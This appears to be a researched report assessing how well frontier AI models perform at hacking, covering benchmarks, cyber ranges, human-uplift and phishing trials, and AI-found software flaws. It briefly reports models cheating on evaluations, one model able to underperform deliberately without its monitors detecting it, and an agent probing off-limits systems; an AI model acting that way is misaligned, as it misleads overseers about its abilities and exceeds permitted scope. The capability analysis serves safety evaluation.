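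Because no one knows the solutions beforehand, Irregular has to predict how difficult each challenge will be. It sorts them into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite by features such as how complex the system is and how thoroughly security researchers have examined it.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, covers three suites, FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and the Atomic Challenges. CyScenarioBench consists of multi-step attack scenarios. The 22 Atomic Challenges each test one skill: attacking a simulated network, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, or evading detection. Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also completed nine of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios and 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. The table below adds Sol's earlier results from July, most of which appear in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against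 Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

| Average success | Sol, July | Sol, September | Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 11% | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 12% | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 5% | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 91% | 85% | 100% |
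| Atomic: evading detection | 56% | 51% | 52% |

Astra's gains on FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench are large. The difficulty labels are less trustworthy, since in September both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The zero on Elite challenges comes from only seven cases, according to OpenAI, and a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

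Sol's results changed between July and September although it was the same model. Its success on Hard challenges more than tripled, while its Atomic averages fell by four to six points. Irregular warns that FrontierCyber scores are comparable only within one version of the benchmark and at one time, because products change and secret flaws become public. The fair comparison is therefore between the two September columns. Even there, the change in Sol's Atomic averages suggests that gaps of about five points mean little. In July, Sol had solved all 22 Atomic Challenges at least once, two more than Astra did in September.

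Evading detection is the only skill that has not improved. GPT-5.5 averaged 54% on it in spring, and Astra averaged 52% in September. By then, Astra had reached 100% on the other two Atomic skills. An attacker who attracts attention may lose the foothold. The agents behind the autumn attacks were also noisy, although the NCSC did not say that they ran on these models.

Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", partly because the model had found and exploited zero-days during the test. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One exploit worked against a common browser's JavaScript engine, for example, but Irregular had switched off a protection that would normally have contained it. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming the same price per token for both models.

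Neither Irregular's report nor OpenAI's system card states who commissioned or paid for the assessment. Irregular wrote that it "worked with OpenAI", and OpenAI calls the work third-party testing. CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reports that Irregular has contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, and SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* reports that the company claims millions of dollars in annual revenue. Irregular was therefore assessing a customer's product, though OpenAI has reasons to want both high scores and low ones.

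### Time horizons

A percentage score depends on which tasks the testers chose, and it can't rise above 100. The time horizon measures ability in hours instead. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. To calculate it, testers estimate how long each task takes people, run the model on all of them and fit a curve such as this one:

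P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a skilled person needs for it and h is the time horizon. The exponent b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a task as long as the horizon, t/h is 1, so P is 50% whatever the value of b.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 2 hours and b is 1. For a task that takes a person 8 hours, t/h is 4, so the model succeeds 1/(1 + 4) = 20% of the time. If the horizon doubles twice, to 8 hours, the model succeeds at the same task 50% of the time. These hours measure how long a person takes, and the model may take far less time.

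AISI prefers a stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In the example, the model with a 2-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the latest published doubling times for hacking tasks. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon doubled every 8 months, then revised the figure in February 2026 to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. The two doublings in the example would take 16 months at the first rate and a little over nine months at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster one. These estimates predate GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

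If AISI leaves out any one model, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for errors in the human times. AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. If all the times were twice too long, the horizon would be wrong but the doubling time would not change. Errors in the times for only the long tasks would change it. For example, a horizon that grows from 15 minutes to 8 hours in 20 months appears to have doubled five times, once every four months. If the 8-hour tasks really take people 4 hours, it doubled only four times, once every five months.

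The test also has only six tasks that take people 8 hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI allowed just 2.5 million tokens per task, a twentieth of what it allowed GPT-5.5 on expert-level tasks. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

AISI used METR's separate tests on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months, which supports its own estimate of the general pace. But GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules or exploited faults in METR's tests unusually often, and OpenAI reported that METR therefore did not consider the model's time horizon a robust measurement.

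### Why real ability may be lower or higher

Benchmark builders favour tasks that software can score, and these differ from real attacks in ways that help the model. The goal is definite, and in a capture-the-flag task the author knows that a solution exists. Agents in ExploitBench can submit work to the grader as often as they like and learn which stages they have passed. A real attacker may spend days on a system with no usable flaw, and has no grader to help decide which leads to pursue or which data are worth stealing. In July Irregular found that Sol did worse when it had to keep a long operation coherent or make quick decisions, two abilities that short tasks barely test.

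Cheating can also raise scores. According to OpenAI, AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in AISI's hacking tests, and GPT-5.5 in 15%. If a cheating attempt works and testers miss it, they record it as a success.

Other errors make models look weaker than they are. In Lee and Brumley's tests, GPT-5.5 completed its one exploit only with OpenAI's own tool set-up, not with the standard one that all the models used. AISI says its time-horizon tests understate what models can do because they use simple tools and a small token budget. Low scores on difficult puzzles are also easy to misread without a human comparison. GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's tasks in August 2025, yet Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) reported that it finished 25th in an elite hacking contest that year, ahead of 93% of the human competitors.

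All these tests depend on the model trying. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly in a test without the company's monitors detecting it, though only in experiments that pushed it to evade them. A failure is therefore weaker evidence than a success that involved no cheating or recall. Astra also attempted the unsolved Elite challenges with Irregular's tools and budget, and an attacker with better tools or more money might get further.

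## Tests on simulated company networks

A model that solves hard hacking puzzles may still fail to find its way through a company's network, where nobody tells it which machine matters or whether a route exists. Evaluators test for this with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practising or testing attacks. Much of the best public evidence comes from AISI, which reported in April 2026 that a model had completed one of its ranges for the first time. By December two newer models had broken into a much harder range on every completed run.

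### What a network adds to a puzzle

AISI started with public capture-the-flag challenges and then moved to building its own ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) says it did so because the challenges were too simple and too unlike real networks, and because they poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

An agent solving a puzzle usually faces one target with one flaw, but in a simulated company network it may take over one computer and find many others behind it, most of them dead ends. It has to pick one, recognise if it leads nowhere, then go back and try another. It may find a password in the first hour and not need it until the tenth. It can also crash a server that it needs later.

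In Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models commonly did well at single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but failed when they had to put those tasks in order, follow a plan with branches or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the danger, but they seem to overstate it, since a model that cannot combine its skills is less dangerous than its scores on those tests suggest. The scores become a better guide once models can combine their skills, and evaluators use simulated networks to find out when that happens.

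The length of an operation adds to its difficulty for an AI agent. A complete operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. Even a shorter one produces more text than a model can process at once, so testers have the agent's earlier work summarized during the run. If a summary omits a detail that matters later, the agent has to discover it again.

### Scoring by steps and milestones

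AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, which Folkerts and colleagues described in a 2026 paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The range simulates a small company's network, and the agent has to steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reused the results, groups the steps into nine milestones and counts how many each attempt reaches.

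Testers can count steps only if they know the route in advance. SpecterOps, the security firm that supplied AISI's early ranges, advertises "known completion paths" in *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* and says its scenarios come from attacks its staff have carried out for clients. An agent in such a range is looking for a route that certainly exists and that people have used before.

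Step counts can register progress years before any model finishes a simulation, but they are harder to interpret than they look because the steps differ in difficulty and come in a fixed order. An agent that gets stuck at step 10 never reaches step 11, even if it could have completed it. In April, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test did not measure its ability to attack industrial equipment.

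An average can also hide large differences between attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones over ten attempts. Three attempts reached the end, so the other seven must have averaged only about 18 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the three attempts it finished, and its unsuccessful attempts got only slightly further than a typical attempt by Opus 4.6.

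### Results from April to December 2026

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, completing it in two of ten attempts. Digital Watch reported that AISI had concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. In May AISI published further results, including some from a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Reported | Model | Range | Successful runs |
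|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
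| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The spring figures come from very few attempts, so three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rise from three to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be luck, because two versions with the same 45% success rate would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, so the improvement is probably real.

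The improvement may have been small. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a failure at any of them ended the attempt, a model would need to get each step right about 96% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts, and about 98% of the time to finish 60%.

In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. Nobody was defending either range, the ranges lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it would build harder ranges, including some with active monitoring and staff or systems that respond to attacks in real time.

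### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the hardest of these new ranges, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a path through a network when nobody has deliberately put one there. AISI built it with SpecterOps over five months. The designers analysed the likely threats to the network, and experts then reviewed its security, with help from the NCSC.

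Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the main features of the network, based on AISI's technical report. The network has three separate parts, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive tasks, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines watches for malicious activity and tries to block it. The agents started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI gave them the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part, with no further guidance.

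GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The test had no planned route, and so no fixed steps to count, so the failures don't show how close Sol came.

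GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The five-hour figure made the headlines, but it comes from one of twelve runs.

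AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The twelve runs took more than four days in total, so AISI must have run several at once, which an attacker could also do.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent five months building the network, and that nobody competed with the model to break into it. Some news coverage had mistakenly compared those five months with the five hours the model took to break in. AISI concedes that it cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. A larger token budget is unlikely to explain the success, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens and AISI had allowed up to 100 million on the older range.

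AISI was as impressed by how the models worked as by their score. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before. This matters because a model can find a planted route by recognising a familiar weakness, whereas on Zero Energy the models had to work out a route that the designers had not intended. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, and the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their defences.

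SpecterOps has a commercial tie to OpenAI, whose models did so well. It joined OpenAI's partner network on 5 November, five days before the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra began, and now helps customers use OpenAI's models for security testing (SpecterOps, 2026). It therefore benefits if people think those models are good at hacking. But AISI ran the tests itself and the NCSC helped to review their design, so the tie is only a small reason to doubt the results.

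### What twelve successes in twelve runs establish

If a model's true success rate on the range is p, the chance that it succeeds twelve times in a row is p^12. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

A model with a success rate below about 78% would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time, so AISI can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on Zero Energy is higher than that. For GPT-6 Astra, with 11 successes, the lower limit is about 76%. Counting its interrupted run as a failure would reduce the limit to about 66%, which is still a high success rate for breaking into a hardened network.

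This calculation treats each run as a separate observation, but all the runs took place on the same network. For conclusions about other networks, the sample size is one, and the same formula gives 0.05^(1/1), or 5%. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all hardened company networks, the result would establish with 95% confidence only that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into more than 5% of them. Raising that figure would require tests on other networks, because more runs on Zero Energy would leave the sample size at one.

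The true share could be far higher than 5%. Judging it requires knowing how Zero Energy differs from real networks and whether each difference made the models' task easier.

### How much each caveat matters

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had tightened the safeguards before release. The caveat matters a lot for judging what a criminal with an ordinary account could do today, but it will matter less if open-weight models catch up.

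The configuration error in the range is a bigger problem because it let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details. AISI describes this as assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is therefore evidence about what happens after a break-in, and provides little evidence about whether the models could have got in unaided.

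The error may have given the models more than an ordinary foothold. They could reach systems that included the servers controlling who can log in to what, and a hijacked reception computer on a well-divided network might not be able to reach all of those systems. Starting with an ordinary foothold would arguably matter little, since real attackers often get one easily. AISI's older ranges also started from inside the network, so the comparison with spring is still valid.

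Several smaller differences also helped the models. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked fixes issued since September. Many real organisations are further behind, but the best-run ones, which a hardened range is supposed to represent, are not. The goal was also narrow, as the models did not have to find valuable data, remove it or keep their access for weeks.

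Other differences made the models' task harder. They had no internet access. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, no real employees and none of the forgotten old machines that most companies accumulate. An attacker on a real network has more to search through but also more ways in, including people to deceive. A real network may also contain the remains of someone else's attack. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, reports that one model saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had made earlier. RAND warns that agents could exploit half-repaired systems faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest.

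AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. That is right for Zero Energy as AISI built it, but the results don't set a minimum for real networks, where the models would face something that the range left out.

### Networks with defenders

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system to read the alerts, disconnect a machine or change a password. An attack that set off alerts therefore had no consequences for the models, apart from whatever the automated tools blocked.

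This is the most important caveat because of how long the runs take. The figures below assume that an attack always succeeds unless defenders find and remove the intruder, and that their chance of doing so is the same every hour. The hourly chances are invented, but the times are GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run and the two models' medians.

| Defenders' chance of stopping the attack each hour | 5.3-hour attack succeeds | 15.4-hour attack succeeds | 42.6-hour attack succeeds |
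|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| 5% | 76% | 45% | 11% |
| 20% | 31% | 3% | Under 0.01% |

The success rate for the median GPT-6.2 Astra run falls from 86% to 3% depending on the hourly chance of being stopped, which Zero Energy did not measure. The statistical uncertainty in AISI's result, from 78% to 100%, is small by comparison. The table also suggests that speed matters for more than cost. At a 5% hourly chance of being stopped, the newer model's shorter attack would succeed about four times as often as the older model's, even though both models succeeded in every attempt on the undefended range.

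A low success rate might not protect everyone. If an attacker succeeded against only 3% of defended networks and spent $168 on each attempt, a success would cost about $5,600 on average. A ransomware group with thousands of possible victims could afford that, but a spy who needs to break into one particular company could not rely on a 3% chance.

Published tests with defenders are scarce. The security company Alias Robotics set up an automated defender that closed off connections and changed the network's rules during an attack. According to its paper *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, the attackers' success rate then fell to between 0% and 55%, and in several military-grade set-ups the defender stopped every attack. The company was promoting its own technology, so these figures deserve some suspicion. Even if they are accurate, the range is too wide to show whether a defended network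 is nearly safe or whether attackers would still succeed more than half the time.

Indirect evidence also suggests that defenders would make a difference, since the NCSC described the agents behind the autumn's real attacks as noisy. But OpenAI's models did break into Hugging Face in July, so skills of this kind carry over to at least some live networks.

AISI plans to run other developers' models on Zero Energy, which will allow the first direct comparison between companies' models on this range. It will also split the next version into two tests, one starting outside the network and the other from a deliberate foothold inside it. These will measure breaking in separately from moving around once inside, which will address the configuration error. The new version will not show how long a model can keep operating once someone responds to the alarms. To measure that, AISI would have to add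 the real-time response that it said in April it intended to include.

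## Experiments that compare AI with people, and people with and without AI

AISI's agents broke into Zero Energy without human guidance, but experts had set them up, switched off their safeguards and given them a goal. An unskilled person who wanted to attack a real company would have to do all of this alone. That person might also get some way without AI, using a search engine and ready-made hacking tools. A model's score when working alone therefore can't establish that AI now enables unskilled people to carry out attacks.

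To find out how much difference AI makes, researchers need a randomised trial. They recruit people, give a randomly chosen half of them access to a model, set everyone the same task and compare the two groups. The choice has to be random because people who decide for themselves to use AI may already be better hackers, or worse ones. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates. A simple formula relates it to the solo score:

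uplift = u × (s − b)

Tests of a model working alone measure only its success rate, s. The uplift that AI gives novices also depends on b, their success rate without AI, and u, the share of them who can get the model to work for them. If those novices do exactly as well as the model alone and the others gain nothing, the uplift is u(s − b). Suppose that s is 90% and b is 10%. The uplift is 40 percentage points if half of all novices can get the model to work for them, but only 8 points if a tenth can.

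A biology trial suggests that models can do well on benchmarks without helping novices much. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, some of whom were given models that had done well on biology benchmarks. After eight weeks, those with the models did not perform substantially better than those without. Hacking may be different, because an AI agent can run commands itself but cannot do laboratory work by hand.

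### AI agents against professional testers

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the flaws. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these professionals with several AI agents as they searched for flaws in a large university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The Stanford-led team also ran two versions of its own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other models. The team scored the professionals and the agents on their first ten hours of work.

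| | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Place out of 15 | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 2nd | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 7th | $18 |
| Professionals, average | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1st to 13th | About $60 |

The version that beat nine of the ten professionals cost about as much per hour as a professional's average salary. The much cheaper version came seventh, but over ten hours it cost about $30 per valid finding, compared with $66 for the better version and $87 for the average professional. These figures exclude the cost of the staff who watched the agents throughout and of weeding out false reports. Seven of the 22 findings the two versions submitted were false, compared with two of the professionals' 71. False reports waste a client's time, but a criminal loses only the cost of a failed attempt and runs some risk of attracting attention.

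The agents and the professionals also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS overlooked because it struggled with graphical interfaces. ARTEMIS got into an old server that would not open in the professionals' web browsers.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues had too few participants for a meaningful statistical test, and OpenAI helped to fund the work with an unrestricted gift. Results depended heavily on the agent. GPT-5 beat half of the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS but only two when it ran in OpenAI's own Codex.

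Newer models have done well in narrower comparisons. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on two reverse-engineering tasks from an earlier study with human participants. On a seven-point scale, they could rule out that three of the models, including the open-weight Kimi K3, scored more than one point below the best human group. However, the programs in both tasks were small, and many real programs would not fit in a model's working memory. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that autonomous agents came second overall in a live hacking contest with 95 human participants.

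These comparisons show that agents can do some of the work of skilled people, but researchers set up and ran the agents, so the results don't show that unskilled people can use them.

### Hacking trials with and without AI

In 2024, before releasing its Llama 3 405B model, Meta ran an early uplift study (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 2024). It asked 62 employees, half of them security experts, to spend an hour on a hacking challenge without AI and then an hour on a similar one with the model. Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with AI and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. No novice finished either challenge.

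Everyone worked without AI first, so this was not a randomised trial. Practice in the first hour could have made the model seem more helpful than it was, and tiredness or time pressure in the second could have hidden a real benefit. Meta was also testing its own product and had an interest in finding that it gave people little help.

The best evidence on unskilled attackers comes from a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted chains of linked hacking tasks, and a random half had access to leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of the three chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among more technical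 participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

RAND's uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant, but AI may still have made a difference. If half of the participants were novices (assumed here for illustration), each novice group had about 39 people, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about plus or minus 20 percentage points. A trial of that size could easily miss a real uplift of 18 points. The result on the harder chains is firmer, because people who almost always failed even with AI cannot have gained much from it.

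AI helped novices most at the start of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills or the motivation to continue. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three more attempts to get an answer. The trial therefore measured what people could do with safeguards in place, whereas many tests of AI on its own are run with safeguards switched off.

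Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These figures were not statistically significant either. Because they exclude people who did not finish, they may also understate the benefit to novices: if AI enabled some slower novices to finish, including them would have lowered the AI group's average speed.

In June 2026, a month after publishing the trial, RAND reported that newer AI had made its results out of date. Its researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models publicly available in April. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process got stuck. They concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code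 could now carry out such attacks. That is plausible, but no novices took part, and the researchers, who had spent months on these challenges, may have underestimated how easily a beginner could go wrong.

The newest trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), did give people an agent, but they were experienced testers. The researchers paired 40 testers by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone then had eight hours to attack a copy of the same simulated network. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own.

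| | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings, average | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Found flaws in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems that were off limits | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had more valid findings, a result that chance would produce less than 0.1% of the time if AI made no difference. The effect on reaching the internal network was also large, but the estimate is less precise. The difference was 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24 to 76 if the two groups are treated as independent. One of the testers without AI still had the highest score overall.

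Human skill still mattered. The agent alone found more flaws than most people but kept working on one unpromising system, whereas some testers noticed that it was stuck and sent it elsewhere. However, an agent that got in a third of the time would fail a single run two times out of three, so one failure would be weak evidence that it couldn't get in alone. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience and found that 95% had used AI for it in the past year. If the trial's participants were similar, some of those who had to work without AI may have been out of practice, which would exaggerate the uplift.

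This is good evidence that AI makes capable attackers better, but it does not show that AI turns beginners into attackers. Contest results raise the possibility that beginners gain less. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. The company found large gains for experienced teams but weaker results for less skilled ones. RAND's estimates suggest the opposite, and its comparison is fairer because it assigned AI at random, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle the question.

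### Phishing trials

Researchers have measured phishing more directly, by counting how many recipients click a link. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early trial of spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its target. The researchers randomly divided 101 people, recruited mostly around universities, into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails written by AI, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked.

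Each group had only about 25 people, so the advantage of AI emails over ordinary ones could be from about 19 to 65 percentage points. The tie between AI and the experts is much less certain, because the true difference could be more than 25 points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI researched each person and wrote to them individually. The AI's main advantage was its low cost of about four cents per email, while a person doing the same research and writing by hand took 34 minutes.

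Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They built a system that started with only an email address, and tested it on 7,700 people. According to the security-training company Phishing Tackle, personalised messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each. With so many recipients, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

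Ethical limits make such experiments rare. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to rate AI-written emails instead of sending the emails to unsuspecting targets. The click trials measure victims' behaviour, not attackers' skill. Experts built the tools for both kinds of study, so the results show that personalised phishing has become cheap for someone with a working system, but not that a beginner could build one.

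### Differences between volunteers and criminals

Volunteers may do worse with AI than criminals would. A criminal can spend weeks on an attack, try several models and buy help, whereas Meta's participants had an hour per challenge and those in the RAND and DeepSeek trials had eight hours. But criminals also have to choose a victim, avoid arrest and turn their access into money, and none of the hacking trials included these steps. More time would not necessarily widen the gap between people with and without AI, because those without it would also learn.

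Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. Almost nine months passed between the start of RAND's trial and its publication, long enough for the time horizon to double nearly twice at the rate AISI estimated in February. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), the journal version of the phishing trial by Heiding and colleagues, reports the same click rates they first released about a year and a half earlier.

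A bigger problem is that agents may make the user's skill irrelevant. If an agent needs only a goal, almost anyone who can obtain and start it will do about as well as the agent does alone, and tests of the agent alone become a good guide to what beginners can do with it. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) argues from six years of student hacking contests that people can already get the right answer without learning the skill. However, contest puzzles are much simpler than company networks, and in the DeepSeek trial people got further with the agent than the agent did alone. GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human help on Zero Energy, but its public version has safeguards that a beginner would have to get past.

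### How little evidence there is about novices

Together, the Meta and RAND studies included fewer than 190 novices, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. By comparison, Irregular tested Astra alone on 226 challenges in a single suite, and testers can repeat such tests for each new model. None of the trials gave novices a current frontier model or made them face active defenders.

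Of the six claims that make up the idea of a new phase, this evidence gives the least support to the one about less skilled attackers. Investigators have reported cases of unskilled criminals using AI, but we can't tell from a case what the criminal would have managed without it. The claim may well be true, since April's public agents solved challenges that almost no one in RAND's trial had solved. To test it, researchers could give a random half of a group of beginners a current agent with its normal safeguards, let the rest use search engines and existing hacking tools, and have both groups attack a defended network.

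## Flaws AI has found in real software

A flaw in a widely used program is easier to check than trials with volunteers, which are slow, or a company's tests of its own models, which outsiders usually can't repeat. The program's maintainers can examine the code to see whether the flaw is real, no matter who found it or how.

### How outsiders check a finding

Security researchers mostly follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the program's maintainers privately and gives them evidence of the flaw. The maintainers reproduce the problem, write a fix and obtain a public identifier for the flaw in a shared catalogue of vulnerabilities. They may send the fix early to large companies that distribute the software, under an embargo, an agreement to keep quiet until a set date. On that date they publish the fix, and users can start to install it. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI-found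 bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI has its own five-stage plan for flaws that AI finds, under which the maintainers decide who learns first.

A fix is better evidence of a real flaw than an identifier, which can be assigned before anyone has repaired anything. Maintainers rarely rewrite working code to fix a problem that does not exist. But even a published fix does not show how much of the search a person did, how many false alarms came first or what the work cost. Companies also choose which discoveries to publicise. A confirmed flaw is therefore good evidence that people using AI found something real, but weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone.

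### Big Sleep, Mythos Preview and Astra

One of the first confirmed cases came from Big Sleep, an agent that Google built to look for vulnerabilities. In November 2024 Google announced that the agent had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program inside most phones and web browsers. SQLite's developers fixed it on the day they learned of it, before the faulty code reached an official release. Google's researchers had directed the agent to recent code changes rather than leaving it to search the whole program unaided. In August 2025 Google announced 20 more flaws, mostly in open-source software, and withheld the details until maintainers could fix the flaws.

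In April 2026, Anthropic made much larger claims for Mythos Preview. According to the website mythos.one, the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another, in the video-processing program FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tools had missed it despite running five million times. The published check on these claims covered only 198 of the model's reports. Security contractors reviewed them and agreed with the model's severity rating for 89%.

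Anthropic then gave about 50 organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could search important software for flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reported a total of more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity and credited them to the company and its partners together. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 more participants, credited them to the partners alone.

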